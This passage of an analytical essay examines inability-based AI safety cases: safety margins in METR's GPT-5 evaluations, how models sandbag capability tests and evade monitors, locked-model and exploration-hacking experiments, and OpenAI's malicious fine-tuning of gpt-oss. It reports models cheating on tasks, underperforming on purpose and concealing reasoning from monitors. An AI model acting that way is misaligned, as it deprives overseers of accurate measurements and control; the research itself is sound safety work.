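A developer can also build the margin into the threshold. In the worked example, multiplying the measured horizon by 1.5 and by 2.8 and comparing the result with 40 hours is the same as comparing the original measurement with 9.4 hours. Google DeepMind takes this approach. It planned "early warning evaluations" to show when a model was approaching a Critical Capability Level, its term for a capability threshold, and intended to run them often enough to have notice before a model reached that level (Google DeepMind, 2024). In February 2025, the second version of its framework attached a specific "alert threshold" to these evaluations.

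*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical essay on the framework's first version, says the evaluations were meant to have a safety buffer of at least six times the effective compute. DeepMind would repeat them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* describes the early warnings as an attempt to make gaps of that size acceptable.

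A sixfold buffer is only just enough to cover a sixfold increase in compute between tests. A model that falls just short of the alert threshold at one test could reach the critical level by the next, even if the testers had elicited everything it could do. The buffer would have to be twelvefold to also cover an enhancement worth another doubling of compute. Under the three-month rule, testers would catch some of the company's own fine-tuning sooner, but not improvements that outsiders made with a stolen copy.

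If a model reached the evaluation threshold before suitable safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would pause deployment or development, or introduce extra measures such as a more precise early-warning test. A second test makes sense if the first was deliberately easy, but it lets the company respond to an alert by testing again. In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a speaker from the company said that its tests were "definitely not at the threshold" where it would think radical action justified. Such tests can show that a model is still far from dangerous, but once a model passes them, they give little idea of how close it is to being dangerous.

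### METR's arguments about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

Two METR assessments of OpenAI models in 2025 are the fullest published inability arguments that include a margin. METR examined whether the models, or their near successors, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold or carry out "rogue replication", which means acquiring the resources to run independently of people and resisting shutdown. METR regards both abilities as precursors of an AI takeover, and thinks the overall risk of a takeover is low if a model has neither.

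METR evaluated GPT-5 for three weeks, and OpenAI summarised the findings when it released the model in August 2025. METR thought it unlikely that GPT-5 had either capability, or that it could significantly mislead researchers about its abilities or sabotage AI development. These conclusions held "with some margin", and would probably still hold after another improvement no larger than the one from OpenAI's earlier o3 to GPT-5, which had raised the horizon from 1 hour 30 minutes to 2 hours 15 minutes.

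METR later recognised that a margin defined in this way is circular, because nobody can tell whether a new model falls within the permitted improvement until they have measured it. METR now prefers to define margins by inputs that are known in advance, such as calendar time or computing power. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, it asked what capabilities OpenAI might reach in the following six months.

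METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. It resampled its data many times, each time estimating the current horizon and the growth rate for OpenAI's models. It then projected each horizon forward as though OpenAI had reached it 60 days earlier, because the company might have been using a similar model internally before release. METR's worst case was the 97.5th percentile of these projections, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable methods would give a figure below 20 hours.

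The worst case is about five times the measured horizon. The top of the measurement's confidence interval is 2.2 times the measured value, which leaves a factor of roughly 2.3 for growth.

METR argued that a tenfold speed-up and rogue replication would both require a horizon longer than 20 hours, though it did not say how much longer. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would still fail more than half the time at hypothetical tasks such as rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, and would probably fail more than a fifth of the time at some day-long tasks. A tenfold speed-up would need almost full automation, because reviewing and correcting AI-written code often takes more than a tenth of the time a person would have needed to write it. Rogue replication would require even greater reliability, since people would be trying to detect and stop the model. METR added that agents do worse in practice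 than on its tests. For example, some agents that could solve hour-long programming problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

The argument also depended on assurances from OpenAI, which METR assumed were true and did not verify independently:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- The results fitted what OpenAI expected from the increase in training, and it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted them.
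- OpenAI had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically.
- It did not rely on the model for critical safety work, and did not let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight.

OpenAI also shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound. Its communications and legal teams had to approve the report, though METR says their review changed none of its conclusions.

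METR said its argument could fail if an algorithmic breakthrough or an exceptionally large increase in computing power broke the trend, and it had been making forward projections for only about eight months. The argument could also fail if the model had deliberately underperformed, or if a model could contribute to a takeover by sabotaging work at an AI company without having either precursor capability.

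The projection has no separate factor for untried elicitation, though it includes some indirectly because developers' improvements to finished models are part of the historical trend. For the rest, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance and its own checks, which were good tests of known methods. METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It also tried OpenAI's Codex software, which did worse than METR's usual setup, with a horizon of less than an hour, and a simple program with compaction, which also seemed to do worse.

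Scoring decisions had more effect. METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had cheated. If it had counted them as successes and dropped seven faulty tasks, the horizon would have been about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, and it had good reason to count cheating as failure. But if that upper limit also grew by a factor of 2.3, it would reach 40 hours by April 2026, twice METR's bound.

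### A horizon of 11 hours, or more than 270

By June 2026, cheating had made the horizon almost impossible to measure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
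|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. With the margin from the worked example, even the lowest would project to 48 hours and fail.

METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far beyond others. This argument is weaker than the one from November, when METR used a measurement to check that the model was on the trend. This time it relied partly on the trend instead of a measurement, and the trend cannot show whether a particular model has departed from it.

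METR was also running out of tasks hard enough to measure more capable models. Since May 2026, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The upper bound in its November report was 20 hours, so METR could not have used its tests to distinguish a model just below that bound from one well above it. METR has since listed another evaluation report, dated 22 September 2026, on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Its newer proposals, in *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, cover alignment, the control of agents inside a company, and how much AI is accelerating the company's research.

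### Surprises and fast progress

Anthropic's margin excluded "surprising advances", and METR's excluded breaks in the trend. Neither covers a new kind of elicitation, except by luck, because developers and evaluators estimate margins from methods they already know. An estimate based on better prompts and tools would have given little indication of how much models gain from reasoning at length before they answer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, companies should take account of how accurate similar past assessments were. This would help if evaluators retested old models with new methods and recorded how much each result changed, but the next new method could still have a larger effect than any earlier one.

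Growth is easier to estimate, but the rate depends heavily on the period chosen. METR's figures give a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. At these rates, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.9, 2.6 and 4.1 respectively over six months. Replacing the four-month doubling time in the worked example with 89 days lowers the longest horizon that passes from 9.4 to 6.5 hours, with no change in elicitation.

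People who follow the trend closely have also underestimated it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee wrote that forecasts of software engineering made a month earlier already felt much too conservative. The old rate of growth implied that the leading model would have a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours at the end of 2026, but METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May.

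### The cost of a wide margin, and the case for retesting

A very large margin could protect a developer against surprises, but it would also require strong safeguards for models that may be harmless. With an elicitation factor of 3, the 6-hour model in the worked example fails. Yet if no better elicitation exists, its successors will reach only 17 hours after six months, less than half the threshold. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not show otherwise, and it expected this might last for "a substantial period" with models that were not demonstrably close. Anthropic thought the security standard it would then have to meet would take 5 to 10% of its employees.

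A developer can set a lower capability level cautiously if reaching it triggers milder measures rather than the most demanding safeguards, because false alarms are then less disruptive. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to its framework, below the critical ones. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, they trigger an assessment and safeguards in proportion to the risk. One of the levels in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* concerns stealth and situational awareness, the abilities at issue in the company's earlier argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

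Defenders of margins can also reply that if the developer retests regularly, a margin has to cover only the interval between tests. With a three-month interval, the 10-hour model in the worked example projects to 25 hours instead of 42, and passes. With an elicitation factor of 3, it would still fail, at 50 hours, because testing more often reduces the growth between tests but not the gains from methods that someone could use today.

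Retesting works well while the tests can still measure the model, but less well for dangers that arise inside the company. METR noted that if it had found such dangers in GPT-5, the best time to act would have passed by the time it got access, because OpenAI could already have been using the model internally and thieves could have stolen it. Tests during training would have given more warning.

The margin also has to cover the time needed to evaluate a model, reach a decision and install new safeguards, on top of the gap between tests. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, and Anthropic aimed to finish its full assessment and decision within about a month. If a developer tests every three months, takes a month to reach a decision and needs two more to install safeguards, the margin has to cover six months, and the 10-hour model fails.

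## What if the model is hiding what it can do?

A safety margin allows for better methods that nobody has tried yet, but it assumes the model did its best on the tests. A model that sandbags fails on purpose, so the elicitation gap can vary with the purpose of each test.

Ordinary under-elicitation comes from the testers' shortcomings. A harness that discards a model's reasoning will lower its scores at both chess and virology, so testers can get some idea of the error from harmless tasks. A sandbagging model has no reason to fail at chess, but it may have a strong reason to fail a test that could delay its release. The error may therefore be largest on the tests that matter most for safety, and a margin estimated from harmless tasks won't cover it. More trials don't help either. In the earlier example, where 300 of 1,000 models have a capability, suppose 75 of the 300 successfully conceal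 it. Even if the test catches the other 225, a model that fails it still has about a 10% chance of having the capability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer could cause a model to underperform by accident, for example through a shallow attempt to remove dangerous knowledge, and that a dishonest developer could train a model to fool its evaluators. The most worrying case is a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, that hides its abilities to protect those goals. Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* contrasts this with other risks from misalignment, where the concern is usually that a misaligned model scores at least as well as an aligned one. This difference partly helps the developer, because most training rewards better performance and so discourages sandbagging.

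A developer can respond to the suspicion by arguing either that the model is unlikely to be sandbagging or that training would have removed any sandbagging.

### Is the model able to sandbag?

If a model lacks the abilities that deliberate failure requires, its failures must be genuine. This is itself an inability argument, and Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, set out its structure. They define scheming as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals, and break the risk into three factors:

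P(unacceptable outcome from scheming) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can scheme) × P(unacceptable outcome | will scheme)

A "scheming inability" argument holds that the first factor is low. To scheme, a model has to realise that someone with opposing goals oversees it. It then has to bide its time, evade the oversight or try to change the overseer's goals. Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro was largely of this kind. A "harm inability" argument holds that the last factor is low, because even a scheming model could not do serious damage without safeguards in place.

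The last factor is hard to measure because it concerns a scheming model, which has the most reason to fail capability tests on purpose. The first factor, scheming ability, has a different problem, because a model that lacks the ability gets the same low score as one that has enough of it to fail deliberately. Balesni and colleagues accept that a developer cannot rely on a model's inability to sandbag when testing for the abilities that sandbagging requires.

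A model may need only modest abilities to hide what it can do, since holding back is an obvious response to a test of whether it could escape control. By December 2025, according to Taylor and colleagues, leading models could show awareness that they were being evaluated, behave differently when they were, and adjust their performance to resemble a weaker system. AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report found that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted to, but found no evidence yet that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to a summary by the law firm CMS in *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026).

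Models have since become quick to suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Alignment evaluations examine how a model chooses to behave, not what it can do, so the figure doesn't show how often the model suspects a capability test. A model that suspects a test may also still do its best. But a developer would struggle to argue that such a model couldn't tell when to sandbag.

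Researchers can test whether suspicion leads to underperformance by changing what a model believes and seeing whether its score changes. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model answers harmless data-analysis questions, with a note falsely presenting them as part of a dangerous-capability test. Fine-tuning on synthetic documents then reinforces the model's belief that the test is real. A fall in the score would indicate a propensity to sandbag, even if nobody knew how well the model could do at full effort. A steady score would be reassuring only if the documents had changed the model's belief.

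### Would sandbagging show in the scores or the reasoning?

Sandbagging might also show up as a break in a trend. If larger models have steadily done better on a dangerous task and the newest one does worse, testers should investigate. Balesni and colleagues suggest testing models at regular steps in general capability so that such breaks are easier to see. The method requires capabilities to grow predictably and the models to differ only in size or computing power. Commercial models differ in many other ways, and some capabilities may appear abruptly. Measurements may also be too imprecise to reveal a dip, as METR's time horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol were.

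A model's pattern of successes and failures can also be a clue that it is sandbagging. Models usually do worse on harder questions, so one that solves hard problems and fails easy ones of the same type looks suspicious. If a sandbagging model fails only a few important tasks, those failures stand out from its other results, but failing more widely makes it more likely to fail during ordinary training, where engineers are working to improve it. The pattern is less useful for unusual abilities, such as controlling its own internal activity well enough to fool a detector, because nobody knows what score to expect.

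Testers can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it intends to fail. Balesni and colleagues think this can work while a model reasons about scheming in plain language. It becomes much harder if the model can disguise its reasoning, and they considered it impossible with 2024 methods if the model could scheme without writing anything down. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told models to sandbag and had an AI monitor read their output. The monitor approved 2–6% of the successful attempts when the models did not know about it, and 16–36% when they did. It still caught most of them, but a developer who relied on it to confirm that failures were genuine would have accepted a substantial share of the fake ones.

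### Would training remove it?

The other approach is to accept that a model may be sandbagging and train it until it stops, using one set of tasks for training and another to measure its ability.

Training can only remove sandbagging that occurs during training. If testers draw the training and test sets at random from a large pool of similar tasks, a model that sandbags in one set will probably do so in the other. But collections of dangerous tasks are often small. If testers split ten tasks evenly and the model sandbags on only one, a task about colluding with other AI systems, there is an even chance that this task falls in the test set and the model is never trained on it. Long tasks add another problem, because the model continues from the demonstrator's earlier steps in training but from its own in the test. Balesni and colleagues leave open whether an advanced model could notice this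 difference and sandbag only in the test.

The training signal must also penalise underperformance. In supervised fine-tuning, this requires demonstrations at least as good as the model's own best work, so they can't come from a model that was sandbagging. They must also suit the model's strengths. In an example from Balesni and colleagues, a model can solve physics problems either by exact derivation or by writing a simulation. If it is better at simulation but every demonstration is a derivation, fine-tuning may steer it away from its best method. In reinforcement learning, the graders must be able to tell better answers from worse ones. Both requirements become harder to meet as models overtake the people who write the demonstrations and do the grading.

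Finally, the training has to remove the behaviour it penalises. A few examples might be enough, because "stop sandbagging" is a simple change, and a few examples can remove a habit of refusing. However, if a model sandbags on only a small fraction of tasks, correcting it barely improves the average result, so training may leave the behaviour in place. The idea that an advanced model might resist supervised fine-tuning, called gradient hacking, is speculative. Reinforcement learning has a more practical weakness, because it strengthens only behaviour that the model tries. If a model avoids its best approach throughout training, which researchers call exploration hacking, that approach never earns a reward.

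### Locked models and a blind test

To test how well training reveals a model's hidden ability, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), by Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, describes models trained to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contains a password. Fine-tuning on a few high-quality demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability without the password, even when the demonstrations covered only a restricted domain. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, though somewhat less reliably.

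*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) added models locked by circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal processing is disrupted on chosen kinds of request. According to Mahran, prompting alone recovered the abilities of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's ability.

In those experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, ran a blind test in which a red team prepared five models and a blue team had to identify the sandbaggers. The red team trained two of the models, Cedar and Oak, to underperform without a password. Cedar imitated a smaller model on a broad range of tasks, while Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. Of the three benign models, two had odd but harmless habits meant to raise suspicion,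 and the third was a copy of a small model padded to look bigger. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

| Model | True status | Blue team's credence in sandbagging, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags broadly | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on hacking tasks | 93% | 49% |
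| Baobab | Benign, overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, padded copy of a small model | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the blue team classified one of five models correctly and was confident that only Cedar was fit to deploy. With access to training, it classified two correctly. The figures in the table may be exaggerated because the blue team could win only by giving sandbaggers at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and benign models at most 50%.

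The result is better for inability arguments than this score suggests, because they depend on testers recovering a hidden ability, whether or not the testers can tell it was hidden. Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored both sandbaggers' performance. The blue team didn't have time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, but a later check raised Oak's score there by about 35 percentage points. The same training raised Baobab's score on a set of hard science questions by 10 points, which misled the blue team but would only make a safety case more cautious. Some of the gains came from learning new abilities rather than recovering hidden ones. At tic-tac-toe, most models reached nearly 100% because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves.

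The demonstration had to come from the task the model was sandbagging on. Training on other tasks helped with Cedar but not with a selective sandbagger such as Oak, and training the models not to refuse requests recovered nothing. A developer may therefore need worked examples of the dangerous task, which may not exist or may be too hazardous to produce. Taylor and colleagues add that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag because of their own goals. They had only ten models, including those from a practice round, and one blue team, so they don't estimate how often the methods would succeed.

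### When reinforcement learning fails

Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) give the clearest demonstration of exploration hacking so far in *Exploration Hacking*. They trained a reasoning model to underperform on coding problems whenever it saw signs of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases without those signs and about 20% with them. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers, a weakly locked version improved to two or three times its initial score in the evaluation setting. A strongly locked version's score stayed flat there, while it kept its full ability elsewhere. In a similar experiment on biology questions, the locked model got worse in the evaluation setting even though the training rewarded accuracy.

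Reinforcement learning had mostly recovered the hidden abilities of the password-locked models of 2024. Jang and colleagues attribute the difference to the older models having imitated a weaker system, whereas theirs reasoned about how to underperform and followed a consistent policy. A developer who saw no improvement in the newer models after extensive reinforcement learning might well conclude, wrongly, that they lacked the ability.

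Supervised fine-tuning worked on the same models. About 100 training steps on good solutions from a smaller model restored the strongly locked coder to its normal level. On the biology questions, ten steps raised accuracy in the evaluation setting from 80% to 98%. Monitors that read the models' output could also distinguish them from models that were simply weak. Jang and colleagues expected these countermeasures to work because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do so through narrow training. They also found that leading models without such training could reason explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about how they were being trained, but mostly lacked a tendency to act on that reasoning.

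Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always recover the most hidden capability, though Clymer and colleagues called it the gold standard in 2024. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four models prompted to underperform. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score about 25%.

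| Model | No elicitation | Five examples in the prompt | Random noise in the weights | Low-cost fine-tuning | Targeted intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24% | 16% | 33% | 65% | 71% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27% | 73% | 56% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47% | 51% | 46% | 60% | 64% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17% | 20% | 41% | 74% | 77% |

Giving Qwen3-32B a few examples recovered more of its performance than fine-tuning did, but giving them to Mistral-24B lowered its score. Niyigaba and colleagues also tested two password-locked models from *The Elicitation Game*. These scored 28% and 18% after full fine-tuning, but 58% and 51% with five examples in the prompt. A safety case that reported only the fine-tuning results would have badly understated what both models could do. Evaluators should therefore try several kinds of method and report the best score.

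The targeted intervention in the last column compares the model's internal activity when it answers honestly and when it sandbags, then adjusts the small parts of the network whose connections weaken most. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) apply a related idea to three smaller models in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*. They find the direction in a model's internal activity that represents the intention to sandbag. Resetting it to its honest value at a single layer restores the full capability. Both methods need a sample of honest behaviour for comparison. Researchers who have built or prompted the sandbagger can get one, but a developer who asks an unfamiliar model to be honest can't be sure that it complied.

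### Why behaviour alone gives no upper bound

Mahran proves that purely behavioural tests cannot make up for this missing reference. The proof concerns which inputs a system can tell apart. Let *P*_C(*s*) be what system C perceives in an input *s*. If C perceives two inputs as the same, it has to treat them alike, so its reply is some function *E* of what it perceives:

C's reply to *s* = *E*(*P*_C(*s*))

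Now take a model B that can tell apart every pair of inputs that C can, and perhaps more. B can ignore its extra distinctions, so some function *h* turns what B perceives into what C perceives, and B can reply:

*E*(*h*(*P*_B(*s*))) = *E*(*P*_C(*s*))

B now gives the same reply as C to every possible input, so even the most skilled evaluator, asking unlimited questions, could not tell them apart from the replies alone.

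But if B cannot tell apart two inputs that need different replies, it must get at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tries both will see the failure. Tests can therefore show that a model is able to draw a distinction, but they cannot show that it is unable to unless the model cooperates, meaning that it passes whenever it can. Mahran concludes that a safety case based on behaviour alone must assume this cooperation.

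The proof assumes that each reply depends only on the current input, with no memory of earlier tests. It also shows only that a suitable set of replies exists. To produce them, a real model would have to know how the weaker system behaves and be able to work out its replies. The ability to tell inputs apart also doesn't imply competence, since a program that only copies its input distinguishes every input but can't solve any problem.

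The theorem shows that perfect concealment is possible, but not that it is likely. A failed test can still be good evidence of inability if there is independent reason to think the model was trying. An imperfect imitation can also be enough, since Cedar fooled a team that had spent 160 hours on five models. The theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments in which fine-tuning recovered hidden abilities, because it applies to a fixed model and fine-tuning changes the model. But it also applies to the fine-tuned model, which might still be hiding abilities.

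Evidence from outside the model's behaviour can limit what the model can hide. Mahran shows that a model that controls one source of information can conceal only what all the other sources miss, provided that the evaluator checks the sources against each other and the model cannot influence the others. On this account, a model's written explanation of its answer adds little, because the model produces both. A computer log that the model cannot edit is better, as is a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, as long as the model can't shape that activity to fool the probe.

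In AISI's blind test, probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. A probe that finds nothing may have missed a distinction the model makes. Another option is to add random noise to a model's weights, which can disrupt sandbagging before it destroys the underlying ability. Mahran cites an experiment in which, across all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, noise raised the scores of models told to underperform. But in tests by Niyigaba and colleagues, noise left the password-locked models at about 16% and the circuit-broken ones at about zero, so a score that doesn't rise is weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

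In a few cases, a developer can show that a model cannot do something without relying on the model's behaviour. Balesni and colleagues give the example of GPT-2, an early text model from OpenAI, which cannot process audio because of its architecture and training data. Such an argument is much harder to make about hacking or biology, because the training text of a large general-purpose model usually covers both.

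## Can the argument hold once a model's weights are public?

If a developer learns that its model was sandbagging, it can restrict or withdraw the model as long as it still controls the weights. Once the weights are public, retesting may still show that an inability claim was wrong, but the people the developer worried about may already have copies that nobody can recall.

Publishing a model's weights also removes most of the alternatives to an inability argument. Someone running a private copy can leave out the monitoring and filters that the developer uses on its own servers, and can train the model not to refuse. To guard against misuse, the developer therefore has to rely largely on what the model cannot do.

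The claim then has to hold for a set of elicitation methods, *E*, that never stops growing. A company that hosts its model needs a margin only for methods people might invent before the next scheduled test. Once the weights are public, the elicitation factor in that margin has no end date. Someone may use the same weights five years from now with better software, cheaper computing power and training examples written by a much stronger model. The margin calculation does become easier in one way, because published weights are fixed and the developer doesn't have to allow for growth in its next models.

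Public weights make it easier to check a developer's claim that a model cannot do something. Any competent team can fine-tune the model and try to prove the developer wrong, without asking for access. If a team succeeded, defenders would be warned, but attackers would also learn what is possible.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI faced this problem in August 2025, when it published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers of earlier open models had typically reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that a determined attacker would retrain the model first. The OpenAI team therefore trained a near-final version of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They call this malicious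 fine-tuning.

OpenAI's testers assumed an attacker who has strong technical skills, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who cannot build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The testers used OpenAI's best training methods, so their technique was probably better than that of almost anyone outside a leading laboratory.

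The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and with a little tuning the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, the team then trained it on public and internal datasets to search the web while reasoning. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so the team had another OpenAI model, o3, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

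They compared the result with expert scores on four tests.

| Biology test | Expert score used for comparison | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response: long answers about the stages of making a biological threat | about 20% | Above |
| Tacit Knowledge: multiple-choice questions on things known mainly to people in the field | 80% for the experts' most common answers | Below, but one point above o3 |
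| ProtocolQA: finding errors in published protocols | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench: finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Below |

The hacking results were weaker. The team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the trained model three percentage points below o3 on the professional-level challenges. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Supervised fine-tuning and having the model choose among several possible actions added at most four points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought this would deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system, but might be feasible for a well-funded attacker searching open-source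 code for flaws.

OpenAI requires stronger safeguards for models that reach a threshold it calls "High". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats. Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3 on every biology test but one and on all the hacking tests. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field even after this training, and the company released it.

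The conclusion about hacking had plenty of room for error, since OpenAI judged even its best models to be well below High there. The conclusion about biology had much less, because in July 2025 OpenAI had decided as a precaution to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in that area. The threshold therefore lay somewhere between o3 and ChatGPT Agent, and a model only slightly weaker than o3 was not far below it.

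The tests may also have missed some of what the model could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their specialist training data was small and their software simple. They had filtered hazardous biology out of the original training data and did not test the effect of adding it back, which they note might help an attacker more than reinforcement learning did. OpenAI also describes its capture-the-flag scores as likely lower bounds.

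### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR and other outsiders to review the plan while there was still time to change it. METR (2025) read an early draft, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a trial of the method on another model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17.

Several of these improved the elicitation. OpenAI trained on examples with planted protocol errors partly because METR had advised using data closer to ProtocolQA. OpenAI also fixed a version of that test that had overestimated the models' performance, reported refusals separately from failures of ability, showed how scores changed with more attempts, and described the attacker's resources. It set aside a proposal to apply its multiple-attempt software to every test because it expected little further gain.

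The most serious gap was the lack of a public threshold for classifying a model as High. METR asked for clear criteria, such as which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it decides through a holistic process. It later added that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not how far either model was from High.

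METR noted that o3 had beaten the experts in all of OpenAI's four earlier biology evaluations except ProtocolQA. One reviewer recommended dropping it from the threshold because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, arguing that it measured something the other tests did not, and added TroubleshootingBench, which draws on procedures that are not online. That was a sensible response to one weak proxy, but much of the biology conclusion still depends on how well models find written errors in protocols.

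METR's review was narrow by design. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and did not ask METR to judge whether releasing the weights was wise. The review also excluded attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate work and then publishes the new weights, which others could train further. A company that hosts its model could refuse to serve such a customer. OpenAI also listed estimating future retraining costs as a follow-up task, although a claim about permanently public weights depends on those costs.

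METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account, as with METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and final versions of OpenAI's paper, but it kept its conclusions.

### Below a threshold, or no worse than what already exists?

OpenAI also asked whether releasing gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. This question concerns marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from models already available. The answer could be reassuring even for a very dangerous model, because an equally dangerous one might already be public.

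The comparison included DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, all open models from Chinese companies. On most of the biology tests, at least one open model already scored at or near the level of the unmodified gpt-oss. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found in further tests that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek R1-0528. Its lead on SecureBio's automated tests was roughly three to five points when both models could browse the web. OpenAI's follow-up found that Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, which had come out since, were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

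Marginal claims are easier to test than absolute ones because nobody has to decide where the danger begins. A benchmark that overstates what models can do in a laboratory may also overstate it for all of them. OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because the team did not fine-tune the rival models and so underestimated what an attacker could get from them. However, the scores do not capture everything that makes a model useful to an attacker. Wallace and colleagues mention ease of fine-tuning and how often a model makes things up.

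The marginal argument also partly answers the worry about methods invented later. By the time someone finds a much better way to draw out gpt-oss's capabilities, stronger open models will probably exist, and an attacker would have little reason to use the old one. This supports the individual release but doesn't show that the newer models are safe.

Small increases in capability can add up. Suppose each new open model scores three points higher than the best one before it. Every developer can truthfully say its release adds little, yet after ten releases the best open model is 30 points better. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and recommend looking at absolute risk as well. This is becoming more necessary as open models catch up. According to The Decoder, AISI put them four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months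 at the start of 2025, and called the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

The choice of comparison also matters. An open release may add a lot of risk even if a closed model has the same ability, because the closed model's developer can monitor its use and shut down accounts. OpenAI allowed for this only roughly. In biology, it compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that did not refuse, as a stand-in for what an attacker might get from the public version by evading its safeguards.

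### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer might avoid some of these difficulties by making sure the model never learns the dangerous material. To test this idea, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens of text.

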